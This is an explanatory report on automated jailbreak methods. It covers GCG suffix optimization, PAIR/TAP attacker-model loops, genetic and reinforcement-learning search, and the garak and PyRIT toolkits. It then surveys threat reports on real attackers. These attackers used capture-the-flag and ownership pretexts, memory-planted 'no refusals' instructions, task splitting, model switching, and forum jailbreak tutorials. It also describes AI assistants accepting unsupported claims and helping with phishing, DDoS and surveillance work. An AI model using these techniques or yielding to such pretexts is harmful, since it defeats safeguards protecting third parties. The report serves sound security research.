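# Are optimized adversarial suffixes and automated jailbreak tools used outside research?

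## What are optimized suffixes, attacker-model loops and red-teaming toolkits?

A large language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. A chat model such as ChatGPT or Claude is trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. The original text includes material that developers don't want the model to reproduce, such as bomb recipes and hate speech, so they add safeguards. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) list the usual ones in *Tree of Attacks*: further training on human feedback, standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation, and separate filters that block unwanted answers. With these safeguards, a chat model normally refuses to help with a crime.

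A jailbreak is input that gets a model to do something its safety training or filters are meant to prevent. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classes it as a direct attack, meaning the attacker is the person using the system. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or file that an AI system reads while working for someone else. Most of the search methods below can be used for either kind of attack.

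The oldest jailbreaks are hand-written prompts. One well-known family, "Do Anything Now" or DAN, tells the chatbot to play a character who has no rules. These prompts are in plain language, so anyone with a chat window can try them or reword them. NIST says they work because developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse some requests, and the role-play sets these competing objectives against each other. Other manual jailbreaks put the request into a form the model can read but its safety training did not cover, such as Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits.

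Since 2023 researchers have also published programs that search for jailbreaks automatically, and most of this work is open to anyone. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists 34 manual and automated jailbreak methods, 28 of which come with open-source code. Evidence that this code works in a laboratory doesn't show whether people outside research use it. To find out, one has to tell the methods apart.

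### How GCG builds a suffix

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best known of these programs, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG leaves the user's request unchanged and adds a short string, the suffix, after it. The suffix starts as a row of filler characters and typically ends up as a jumble of word fragments and punctuation that no person would write.

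The search needs a score for comparing suffixes. Zou and colleagues used the probability that the reply opens by agreeing, with "Sure, here is" and a restatement of the request. They avoided targeting a complete harmful answer because any request has many acceptable answers, and such a target would fit only one request. They also avoided targeting the word "Sure" alone, because a suffix could produce it by changing the subject to something harmless. A model that has begun by agreeing tends to carry on. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, connect this with earlier findings that safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of a reply.

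Write *r* for the request, *s* for the suffix and *y* for the target phrase, which is *H* tokens long. The loss, the quantity that GCG tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability of that phrase:

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log p(y_{1:H} \mid r, s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(y_i \mid r, s, y_{1:i-1})$$

The loss is about 13.8 if the model assigns the phrase a probability of one in a million, and about 0.7 if the probability is one in two.

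GCG lowers the loss by changing one token at a time in the suffix, which has 20 tokens in the published setting. Each step runs as follows.

1. For each of the 20 positions, the program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the token there. This gives a rough estimate of how far every possible replacement would lower the loss. The program keeps the 256 most promising replacements for each position.
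2. From the resulting 5,120 single-token swaps it draws 512 at random.
3. It runs the model on all 512 altered suffixes and calculates the true loss of each.
4. It adopts the suffix with the lowest loss and begins again.

The gradient only estimates the effect of shifting a token slightly towards another. Tokens can only be swapped whole, so the program has to check each shortlisted candidate by running the model. This still takes far fewer runs than testing every swap. Llama 2, one of the models in the original experiments, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so testing every single-token swap in a 20-token suffix would take 640,000 runs per step. There are around 10 to the power of 90 possible suffixes of that length.

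The word "greedy" refers to the choice in step 4, and "coordinate" to the positions. An earlier program, AutoPrompt, picked one position in advance at each step and tried replacements only there. Zou and colleagues found that searching all positions together worked much better. In their test of getting the small open model Vicuna-7B to output exact harmful strings, GCG succeeded on 88% of the strings, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt.

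A full GCG run has 500 steps of 512 evaluations each, so it takes 256,000 evaluations to produce one suffix for one request on one model. A suffix that has to work for many requests takes more, since the program must score each candidate on each request. With 25 requests and two models, it can take up to 50 times as many. Later researchers have reduced the number of evaluations without changing the design. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, still use 20 tokens and 500 iterations but test 128 candidates per iteration, and they ran their experiments on an RTX 3090, a graphics card made for gaming. Their new method replaces one long search with several short ones and continues the most promising.

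Ben-Tov and colleagues studied why optimized suffixes work by tracing the flow of information inside the open model Gemma 2. In successful attacks, the suffix dominates the information that reaches the last few tokens before the reply begins, while the influence of the harmful request fades almost to nothing in some layers. When they blocked the path from the suffix to those tokens, the jailbreaks consistently failed.

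### White-box access and transfer

An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters and can compute gradients. One with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, sometimes with the probability of each token. GCG needs white-box access because it uses the gradient to make the shortlist in step 1. It can therefore run on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, but not directly on closed models, whose parameters the companies selling access do not release.

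Attackers can get around this barrier through transfer, which means finding a suffix on open-weight models and then sending it to a closed one. Zou and colleagues optimized a single suffix on 25 requests and two sizes of Vicuna at once, adding each new request only when the suffix already worked on the earlier ones. They hoped that a string that breaks several models on many requests would exploit something those models share with closed ones. Vicuna's makers had trained it on ChatGPT's outputs, which may be why the suffixes worked best against OpenAI's models. With several suffixes to try per request, the attack worked on 86.6% of test requests for GPT-3.5 but only 2.1% for Claude 2. Searching longer did not always help, because a suffix can overfit to the models it was optimized on.

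In a smaller, often overlooked experiment in the same paper, one author took the requests for which the suffixes had failed against GPT-3.5 and reworded them by hand, spending at most 30 seconds on each. Nearly all of the reworded requests worked.

Results on newer models depend heavily on model size and how success is judged. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked three open-weight models directly. With GPT-4o as judge, the attack success rate on a standard set of harmful requests was 62.6% for a model with half a billion parameters and 4.0% for one with 20 billion. Counting every response without a phrase like "I'm sorry" as a success would have raised the smaller model's rate to 93.3%. However, each search ran for only 200 rounds of 100 candidates. These 20,000 evaluations are less than a tenth of the original GCG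 budget, so the 4.0% may understate what a longer search could achieve.

### Attacker-model loops

A second family dispenses with gradients and has one language model write jailbreaks for another. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, built the standard example, PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement). It joins an attacker model, a target model and a judge in a loop:

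1. The attacker model receives a goal and a set of instructions, and writes a candidate prompt.
2. The target replies. It has no memory of earlier attempts.
3. The judge decides whether the reply counts as a jailbreak.
4. If it does not, the prompt, the reply and the verdict go back to the attacker model, which writes a new version with the whole history in view.

The instructions steer the attacker model towards logical argument, appeals to authority or role-play, which people also use. Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these conversations in parallel, with at most three attempts in each, so an attack took at most 90 queries. GCG's 256,000 evaluations are about 2,800 times as many. Successful attacks on GPT-4 took 24 queries on average. The loop only needs to send prompts and read replies, so it can work directly on a closed commercial model.

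The results depend heavily on the judge, whose verdicts also determine when the loop stops. Chao and colleagues compared six automatic judges with the majority view of three human experts. They chose Llama Guard because they would rather undercount jailbreaks than overcount them. It wrongly reported a jailbreak in 7% of the harmless cases and missed 47% of the real ones.

PAIR follows a single line of revisions, whereas in TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), developed by Mehrotra and colleagues, the attacker model writes several variations each round. An evaluator model discards those that look unlikely to work before the target receives them. The program sends the rest, scores the replies and carries only the best prompts into the next round. Without branching, the success rate against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%. Without pruning, it stayed within 12 percentage points of the full method's,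 but the number of queries nearly doubled.

### Genetic search and reinforcement learning

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate prompts, scores them, recombines parts of the better ones, makes random changes and repeats. *All in How You Ask for It* (2024) describes an early version by Lapid and colleagues as a black-box counterpart of GCG. The method in *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) starts from a hand-written DAN-style prompt, has a language model paraphrase it into a varied population, and then swaps sentences and words between the members. It scores prompts with GCG's loss, so it needs the probabilities that the target assigns to the agreeing phrase, even though the prompts it produces are ordinary prose.

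Reinforcement learning changes the attacker model itself. A training program rewards the model for prompts that score well and adjusts its parameters so that it writes more prompts like them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the attacker model gets five tries per session, with the target's reply and a score after each, and 32 sessions for every test case. One successful prompt, which a human could easily have written, presents the request as material for a spy thriller. *Jailbreak-R1* (2025) also trains a language model to write jailbreaks, and reports that the model's success rate and efficiency both rose throughout training.

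This kind of training usually requires many queries to the target model. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) avoids them by training a small attacker model against Llama Guard 4, a freely available safety classifier, and sending only the finished prompts to the target. Optimizing a GCG suffix on an open-weight model also avoids these queries. In both cases, the company that runs the target receives only the finished prompts and none of the earlier attempts.

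Nasr and colleagues point out that all these methods repeat the same cycle of proposing candidates, scoring them, selecting the best and updating. They include human attackers, since a person who rewords a failed prompt and tries again follows the same steps.

### Automated does not mean gibberish

GCG's jailbreaks usually look machine-made, which makes them easy to catch with filters that measure how improbable a text is. PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN produce readable text by design. Mehrotra and colleagues list "automated", "black-box" and "interpretable" as three separate properties, and a method can have any one of them without the others.

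A request can also look like noise without being the product of an optimization search. For example, a person can encode one in Base64 in seconds with a free converter.

| Method | What does the searching | Access to the target | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play prompt | A person | Black-box | Readable |
| Base64 request | A person with a converter | Black-box | Gibberish |
| GCG | Gradient search | White-box | Usually gibberish |
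| AutoDAN | Genetic search | White-box | Readable |
| PAIR and TAP | An attacker model | Black-box | Readable |

An investigator who finds a strange string in a log cannot conclude that a program optimized it, and a fluent prompt may have come from a person or a machine. GCG's strange-looking strings are also not typical of the field. Of the 34 methods in Xu and colleagues' table, six need full white-box access, and 23 work on whole prompts rather than individual tokens.

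### What a toolkit adds

Researchers tend to publish an attack as code that reproduces their own experiments. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, complain that much of it needs "significant modification" before it will run anywhere else. A red-teaming toolkit is software that solves this problem by packaging many attacks for testing AI systems. (Red-teaming means attacking a system in order to find its weaknesses.)

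The toolkit garak comes largely from the chipmaker NVIDIA and is based on the design of Nmap, a program that scans computer networks. Components called probes send up to thousands of prompts to a model in one run, and detectors check the replies for signs of failure. Some detectors look for telltale words, while others are trained classifiers. Besides jailbreaks, the probes test for other failures, such as inventing software packages and leaking training data. A log records every prompt that worked.

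Microsoft's PyRIT is more of a construction kit. Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024), in *PyRIT*, divide it into six parts:

- targets, which handle the connection to a model or another endpoint
- datasets of prompts and templates, among them hand-written jailbreaks from a public website
- converters, which rewrite a prompt, for instance by translating or encoding it
- scorers, which assess the replies
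- a memory, which stores every exchange
- orchestrators, which combine the rest into a complete attack

The red-teaming toolkit PyRIT includes GCG, PAIR and TAP. In one trial, PyRIT with GPT-4o as the attacker model passed the first four of ten levels of Gandalf, a public game in which players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password.

Toolkits don't make the underlying attacks stronger, but they automate connecting them to a target, repeating them and reading the answers. Lopez Munoz and colleagues say PyRIT "lowers the barrier to entry" for security researchers, though its licence lets anyone use the code. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) credits PyRIT with moving Microsoft's own testers from fully manual probing to probing supported by automation.

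### Copying, running, adapting

"Using an automated jailbreak" can mean three quite different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Copying a suffix or prompt from a paper or forum and pasting it takes no skill. This can work because some suffixes succeed on many requests besides the one a program made them for. Ben-Tov and colleagues made 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2, each on a single request, and tried them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. But defenders can also find published strings, and Derczynski and colleagues warn that well-protected models may catch some or all of the ready-made prompts in garak.

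Running a published tool means producing new attacks with software that someone else wrote. A garak user can send the stored GCG strings, which is still copying, or have the program generate new ones against a chosen model. Generating new strings takes some computing power, and a tool that queries a live service leaves a record of its attempts there.

Adapting a method means changing it to suit a particular target. Nasr and colleagues did this for 12 published defences. In their reinforcement-learning attacks, they wrote a separate scoring function for each defence and gave the attacker model the section of the defence's paper that explained how it worked. They make a similar distinction when they criticise how researchers test defences, separating fixed sets of old attack strings, generic algorithms, and attacks designed with the defence in mind. Against one defence, the fixed strings worked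 about 1% of the time and an adapted search worked more than 95% of the time.

Both researchers and criminals can use any of the three. Use is operational when the attacker wants the output itself, such as working malware or a convincing fraudulent message, rather than to research, test or demonstrate an attack. Microsoft's staff have run PyRIT in more than 100 of their own exercises, none of which count as operational use, but a fraudster's single run would count if it was meant to get a phishing email out of a model that had refused to write it. A download doesn't prove either kind of use, because researchers and fraudsters download the same files.

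## What do recovered attacker logs and threat reports show?

Attackers' own prompts are the most direct evidence of how they get past refusals. AI coding assistants store conversations on the user's computer, and investigators sometimes find an attacker's copy. Companies that run commercial models can also review prompts from accounts they have linked to criminals or governments. Both kinds of record contain many jailbreaks, nearly all of them readable requests that use a false story or changed wording. Two cases come closer to automation.

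### Logs from attackers' own machines

Cisco Talos, the threat-research group of the networking company Cisco, published the most detailed study of such logs in August 2026. Talos examined files from computers running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Gemini, programs that let a language model write code and run commands. The attackers had exposed the files online by mistake, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*.

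Talos gives no total for the logs or the people behind them, and some cases are much better documented than others. One archive holds 64 sessions from a Brazilian operator. Another holds two sessions in which the assistant took more than 4,200 actions for a Chinese-speaking user. For a French-speaking operator who stole passwords and source code from 54 systems, Talos recovered instruction files but no conversation, so it could not see how that person dealt with refusals. Many users told the model they were hunting for bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. Some may have been telling the truth, but Talos found it hard to distinguish real bounty work from a pretext.

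Talos found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks for confusing a model. In most cases the user claimed to have permission, and the model complied. The study mentions neither optimized suffixes nor attacker-model loops. Their absence from the study is better evidence against the use of suffixes than against the use of loops, because a GCG suffix would stand out in a log, while a prompt written by PAIR could look like one written by a person.

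The most common pretext was claiming to own the target. Another was that the work was part of a capture-the-flag (CTF) contest, in which players break into practice systems for points. The Chinese-speaking user repeatedly called the task a CTF while the assistant worked on live surveillance-camera services. The assistant found recordings that anyone could access without an account.

A bulk-mail operator overcame an AI assistant's objection with one unsupported claim. The operator planned to send a fake "privacy policy update" from a social site called Tubely to millions of old addresses to see which mailboxes still worked. The assistant objected that many of these people had never joined Tubely and called the idea "phishing-adjacent". When the operator answered that the site had once had about 50 million people, the assistant withdrew its objection and concluded that the recipients were Tubely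 users after all. Some of the address lists carried the names of other companies, but the assistant dismissed these as internal labels, an explanation the operator had not offered.

Other users tried to avoid having to argue with the model. A fraudster who probably speaks Russian wrote the pretext into the assistant's persistent memory, a set of notes that the program loads in every session. The fraudster claimed to be a penetration tester, someone whom organisations hire to break into their systems, and instructed the model to act without refusals or warnings and to treat every target as approved in advance. Talos considers this more durable than jailbreaking one prompt at a time, because the actor doesn't have to make the case again. Zou and colleagues wanted their suffixes to be similarly reusable, but the fraudster used a few sentences of ordinary prose.

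Attackers also split a project across sessions and files so that no single request looked dangerous. The operators of Hephaestus, an attack framework of many agents, each with a narrow task, built this splitting into its design and replaced hostile verbs with neutral ones.

### What attackers did after a refusal

The models in the Talos logs sometimes refused, but not consistently. In the Brazilian operator's sessions, the assistant asked for written authorization before running an exploit against a live website. It also declined to build a fake human-resources form for stealing passwords. In other sessions, the same operator wrote "it's my own site" or something similar, and the assistant probed the target and guessed passwords. It tried about 1.9 million passwords against one site, without success.

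A model could also object too late. A user with little programming knowledge wanted a tool for distributed denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic from many machines at once. The user claimed to be testing a home network's protection, and the model built the basic tool. It began to object later, probably because so many devices were connecting. By then the user seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions, which the user insisted were virtual machines. The model kept objecting, but it had already supplied the working parts.

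A Spanish-speaking actor set up an autonomous agent with the persona of a criminal hacker and asked it to find weaknesses in an app that runs inside the messaging service Telegram. The model behind the agent refused. The actor spent a lot of time trying to persuade it, then switched to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly. In at least one of the attacks that followed, the agent copied a database with the details of over 1,300 users.

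This actor had a target and was patient enough to keep trying when the model refused. An automated jailbreak tool might have helped, but the actor solved the problem by changing the model instead.

### Google's reports on Gemini

Google can observe a wider range of attackers than Talos could. It tracks state-backed hacking groups across its services and can match them to accounts on Gemini, its family of models. Its reports since January 2025 show how those groups' methods changed.

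Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) covers use of the Gemini web application by government-backed hacking groups from more than 20 countries and by people running covert influence campaigns. Analysts reviewed the prompts with some help from a language model and found only a handful of attempts to use a known jailbreak, all of which failed. In these attempts, attackers copied public prompts and changed the final instruction, for example to ask for ransomware. Others reworded a request or sent it again, also without success.

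One group pasted public jailbreaks into Gemini and added coding tasks. Gemini wrote a Python script that converted data from Base64 to another format, but refused to write the same thing in VBScript, a Windows scripting language. The group then tried a different public jailbreak to get code for a denial-of-service attack. When Gemini refused again, the group abandoned the session, whereas a program like PAIR would have kept trying. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw no "original or persistent" attempts to attack the model through prompts, and its account of jailbreaking includes no optimized suffixes or attacker-model loops.

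By November 2025 some attackers had found more effective prompts, which Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) compares to social engineering, or deceiving people into giving help or access. The report draws on Gemini activity, malware samples and underground forums. In one case, a group linked to China asked Gemini to find vulnerabilities on a system the group had already broken into, and Gemini refused. The group then claimed to be in a capture-the-flag (CTF) hacking contest and received information it could use for the attack. It later began many other prompts with the same claim, including some about phishing and web shells, which are hidden scripts for controlling a hacked server.

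The Iranian state group TEMP.Zagros also met refusals while developing malware. Its members claimed to be students working on a final university project, or to be writing a paper on cybersecurity. Google is less clear about how well these stories worked.

After a request was refused, the China-linked group changed the framing to a CTF story, saw that it worked and reused it. A person can do such a small search in a minute, and the group had little reason to keep looking once the story had worked. The November report mentions no optimized suffixes or attacker-model loops.

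In the next edition, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in February, Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that the state hackers and influence operations it tracks made no "direct attacks on frontier models" throughout 2025. Google evidently doesn't count lying to a model as a direct attack, since it had described hackers doing this to Gemini only three months earlier. The statement therefore doesn't mean that these groups did no jailbreaking. The same report has a new example, in which the Chinese group APT31 gave Gemini the persona of a cybersecurity expert and asked it to analyse weaknesses in specific American targets. In one prompt, the user posed as a security researcher trying out HexStrike, a tool that connects language models to hacking software.

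The February report also covers Xanthorox, which its sellers advertise as a private, self-hosted AI for producing malware and phishing messages. Google found that it ran on jailbroken commercial models, which included Gemini, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*. A customer of such a service can benefit from a jailbreak without writing one or knowing it is there.

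For the May 2026 edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, Google also used evidence from Mandiant, its business that investigates break-ins at other organisations. The report describes "persona-driven jailbreaking" by groups linked to China and North Korea. One group, UNC2814, told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor or an expert on embedded devices, and said it was checking a router's software. Google calls this a simple form of prompt injection.

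Google also found a persona jailbreak in PROMPTSPY, Android malware that sends Gemini a description of the screen and asks where to tap or swipe. Its built-in prompt first gives Gemini a harmless role to get past the safety filters. The malware sends this prompt automatically, but the text is fixed, and no program searches for a better role.

The May report does contain clear evidence of automated prompting. The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check whether exploits worked. It used this automation to attack other people's software, not to get past Gemini's refusals. But APT45 could evidently send a model thousands of queries, far more than PAIR needs for a single request.

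### Anthropic's cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including some by spies, fraudsters, propagandists and weapons developers. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so unusual jailbreaks should be more common in the report than in ordinary misuse. Still, most of the methods it describes also appear in the Talos logs.

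The report gives a rare figure for how often Claude refused an attacker's requests. An Iranian actor was using free Claude accounts to build spying tools and fake login pages aimed at people inside Iran, and Claude refused nine out of ten of its direct and openly malicious requests. The safeguards worked less consistently when the actor split the project into ordinary-looking web-development tasks and spread them over later, smaller sessions. With Claude's help, the actor built software that recorded keystrokes, took screenshots and extracted saved passwords. A group in northern Yemen that was developing guidance software for rockets and missiles also split its work between sessions, and hid what the software was for. Anthropic blocked many of its requests, but not all.

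Other actors responded to objections by changing the wording. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to score a radio station's staff, partly on their political stance. When Claude flagged the political weighting, the operator kept it under a neutral name. The developers of an election-manipulation platform in Malaysia also met refusals, and negotiated milder wording so they could keep building much the same thing.

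In another case, Claude refused to produce a weekly report for a Chinese police operation to suppress unrest. After further prompting, it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". These exchanges resemble the hand-reworded requests in Zou and colleagues' small experiment, but they involve much newer models and people who wanted the results.

One developer automated a way around refusals without using a jailbreak. The developer's platform gave life-science researchers covert access to American models from countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. Many of the users were virologists, and Claude's biological safeguards sometimes blocked their requests, so the developer added a fallback that sent those requests to a competitor's model. A later version routed biology prompts straight to more permissive models, and the developer wrote a test that failed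 if any of those prompts reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the developer had described its purpose as reducing excessive refusals.

The Chinese AI company Zhipu also switched models to avoid strong safeguards, as the Spanish-speaking hacker in the Talos logs did. Zhipu was collecting answers from American models to train its own, and at first it wanted the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model. Fable's safeguards degraded the results, so Zhipu's staff turned to an older Claude model and another company's leading model, whose safeguards they considered weaker.

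Anthropic doesn't mention optimized suffixes, or any attack in which one model repeatedly rewrites prompts to jailbreak another. It names public attack toolkits such as PentAGI, which several groups used or adapted, but these are designed to break into computer systems automatically, not to overcome a model's refusals.

### Pretexts that leak into attack traffic

Google and Anthropic found most of these pretexts in prompts sent to their own models. The security company Sysdig found signs of the CTF pretext in the traffic that reached the attackers' targets. Clark (2026), in *How attackers are jailbreaking LLMs with CTF framing*, argues that when a model writes an exploit in response to a CTF story, the story tends to carry over into the code.

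The evidence is in details such as the User-Agent, the text a program sends to identify itself to a web server, which normally names a browser. In early June 2026, attacks on five applications came in quick succession from a single internet address, and their User-Agent strings included "ctf-fastgpt-cve". FastGPT was one of the applications, and CVE is the standard label for a publicly listed vulnerability. SecuriTricks (2026), a site that summarises threat reports, also reports that several independent operators left similar traces, some in passwords and cloud session names.

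Attackers gain nothing by announcing a contest to their victims, and the labels had no effect on how Sysdig's systems classified the traffic. Clark therefore concludes that the labels are left over from prompts the operators gave their own models. This is an inference, because Sysdig could not see those prompts, but it fits what Talos and Google saw directly. Attackers could also have typed the labels by hand, though it would be odd for unconnected operators to do so in the same way.

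Sysdig's method can detect the use of any model, including uncensored ones that no company monitors. It is much less likely to reveal an optimized suffix, because a string of gibberish contains no story for the model to repeat. The resulting exploit would probably look like any other.

### Two cases closer to automation

Recovered files show that one attacker had a packaged jailbreaking tool. Unit 42, the threat-research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the files of this attacker, who used a DeepSeek model through Hermes Agent, a framework for running AI agents. The session it reconstructed took place on 7 May 2026. The attacker's setup included three "skills", packages of instructions that an agent can load when needed. One, called "godmode", was for jailbreaking language models.

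The attacker had made another of the skills to break into web-based terminals, but "godmode" came bundled with the framework. The files therefore prove that the attacker had a jailbreaking tool, but they are much weaker evidence that the attacker sought one out. Having the skill installed also doesn't prove that the attacker ran it.

The closest match to an automated search is in Anthropic's report. An AI lab that wanted to copy Claude's abilities sent it more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting its reasoning traces, the text that a model produces while working through a problem. Such labs try to collect these traces because another model can learn from them, and Anthropic tries to keep Claude from revealing them in full. Claude rejected the vast majority of the requests. The lab then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign.

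This was operational use, since the lab wanted the traces as training material. The lab also followed most of the cycle that Nasr and colleagues describe, proposing candidates, testing them and keeping the best. Anthropic does not say whether the lab revised the failures and tried again, as PAIR would, or how the lab came up with so many variations. Few people would write 12,000 by hand, so a program or a language model probably produced at least some.

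However, the lab was trying to get around a measure that protects Claude from imitation, not to extract dangerous instructions, so this was a jailbreak only in a broad sense. The case shows that an organisation will test thousands of prompts when it has the expertise and expects to reuse the ones that work on a huge scale. A fraudster who needs one phishing page would gain much less from this.

A large number of prompts does not prove that a search took place. Google Threat Intelligence Group found a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that also tried to extract reasoning traces, in this case Gemini's. The only instruction Google quotes from it told the model to think in the user's language. The prompts covered a wide range of questions, which suggests the senders were using one trick to collect many answers. Google noticed the campaign while it was under way and protected the traces. It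 attributes extraction attempts of this kind to private companies and researchers, and found none by the state hackers it tracks.

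## What kinds of jailbreak are shared and sold on forums?

Hobbyists share jailbreaks for free on Reddit, Discord servers and prompt-sharing websites. Members of criminal forums and Telegram channels sell them, or post them to build a reputation. They offer prompts, tutorials, leaked system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) and access to chatbots they have already jailbroken. Researchers who have studied these markets since 2023 describe many hand-written prompts and services built on them, but no software that searches for jailbreaks, such as a packaged version of GCG or PAIR.

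Forum posts show what criminals expect other criminals to want. They are weaker evidence than attackers' own logs, because sellers exaggerate and a post rarely shows what buyers did with what they bought.

### Prompts from hobbyist communities

The best known collection of community jailbreaks is in *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023). It draws on 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord, three prompt websites and two open datasets. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks. One of the websites, JailbreakChat, ranked prompts by popularity. According to *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), anyone could upload a prompt, which went online after brief vetting, and users then voted it up or down depending on whether it worked.

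Most contributors were amateurs. The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, 79% of which shared only one. Another 28 accounts kept sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine each. The most prolific user refined and posted 36 jailbreaks on Discord over about eight months, targeting GPT-3.5 first and then newer models as they came out.

Shen and colleagues do not report how many of the prompts were written by a program, but there are some clues. The average jailbreak was 555 tokens long, whereas a standard GCG suffix has 20. The researchers also sorted the jailbreaks into 131 groups by similarity of wording and examined the 11 largest. These contained DAN and its variants, a fictional "developer mode", pairs of characters who give opposite answers, and other readable scenarios. However, an optimized suffix resembles no other text, so it would have been in one of the small groups,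 which the researchers describe only in outline. GCG also came out in July 2023, so its suffixes could have appeared only in the last few months of the collection.

Community prompts can stop working when a developer updates a model, but users can often repair them by changing a few words. After OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the prompts that Shen and colleagues tested worked less than 10% of the time. When the researchers changed a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, their success rate rose from 48% to 86%.

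Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) built a newer, much smaller collection for *PrompTrend*, using programs to scan Reddit, Discord, GitHub, X and security forums from January to May 2025. After removing near-duplicates, they had 198 prompts, 43% of them from Discord, 31% from Reddit and 18% from GitHub. Only 8%, or about 16 prompts, came from security forums. The paper presents the prompts as discoveries by ordinary users but doesn't say whether any were machine-written. Some may have come from researchers, because the GitHub search also covered repositories of security research.

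The clearest use of automation in this study was by the researchers, who planned 71 variations of each prompt, for instance by encoding it, translating it or adding an emotional appeal, and tested them on nine commercial models. Only 2.0% of attempts produced harmful content, with rates from 0.6% for GPT-4.5 to 4.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures include all the variations, so they don't measure how well the prompts worked as originally posted.

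### Prompts, tutorials and leaks on criminal forums

Criminals took an early interest in the same material. The security company Sophos looked at four criminal forums for *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs* and found that many of the posts about language models were about jailbreaks. Some of the jailbreaks were copied from elsewhere, and forum members supplied others.

In the 2026 posts covered by Sophos' *AI in the underground*, forum members similarly share prompt templates and discuss role-play, requests spread over several stages, and step-by-step refinement of a prompt. PAIR automates this kind of refinement, but Sophos does not mention anyone using a program for it. Since January 2026, Sophos has also seen more criminals offering to hire or team up with AI specialists, including "prompt engineers". These adverts suggest a demand for human skill, although the work probably covers much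 more than jailbreaking.

In June 2026 the security company ZeroFox looked for reactions to two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* describes activity in three places:

- On the forum Exploit, a member asked whether anyone had tried a jailbreak on the new models, and mentioned that Telegram channels and bots sold jailbreak prompts cheaply.
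- On the forum ReHub, a Russian-speaking member claimed to have extracted Fable 5's system prompt within a day of its release, found gaps in it and written prompts to exploit them. The member shared a demonstration, the complete jailbreak file and an explanation.
- On Telegram, a seller claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly all major models, including Claude Opus 4.8, ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, but gave no prices.

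ZeroFox found no Telegram offers of jailbreaks for Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Sellers had little time to prepare any, since Anthropic released the models on 9 June and ZeroFox stopped collecting on 16 June. That week, the US government also ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, which would have made jailbreaks for these models harder to test and sell. ZeroFox doesn't report testing the jailbreaks it found, so their quality is unknown. The ReHub member's account describes someone reading a model's instructions and writing prompts to get around them, and doesn't mention an automated search.

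### Trim's tutorial and product

A forum user called Trim went from giving jailbreaks away to building a product around them. The fullest account is *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026), written for the security company Cato Networks. Maor reports that on 13 March 2026 Trim joined a Russian-language cybercrime forum and posted a detailed guide to jailbreaking Claude Opus. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) dates the post to 31 March.

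The guide named six techniques, and Trim claimed to earn a living from them. Maor describes three. In one, the user builds trust with harmless professional questions before making the real request. In another, the user keeps the model focused on the structure of some code rather than its purpose. In the third, the user passes off an earlier refusal as a technical fault and asks again in milder terms. Trim said that this last technique worked "in 90% of cases". Maor reports no test of that figure, though another forum member wrote a detailed reply confirming the methods.

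A person can carry out all three techniques by typing ordinary sentences. The techniques resemble the pretexts and softened requests that Talos and Anthropic found. If Claude still refused, Trim recommended switching to Kimi, GLM-5 or MiniMax, or renting a server for $3 an hour to run a version of GLM-5 with its refusals removed. Maor doesn't mention advice to run a program that searches for a better prompt.

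Trim also directed readers to a Telegram reseller offering grey-market Claude API keys, the codes that let a program use a paid model, for $4. The guide was free, and Trim openly described it as a way to earn trust on the forum.

Trim returned on 21 June with AI Pentest Checker, a program that scans websites for security weaknesses. It combines 14 scanning tools with two language models. Claude Opus 4.8 works on the most serious vulnerabilities, and GLM-5 writes reports on how to exploit them. Trim advertised a full assessment and a PDF report in under ten minutes. The first 50 testers could use the program for free, and Trim sought partners to help make money from it. Maor calls it a commercial platform but gives no evidence of paying customers.

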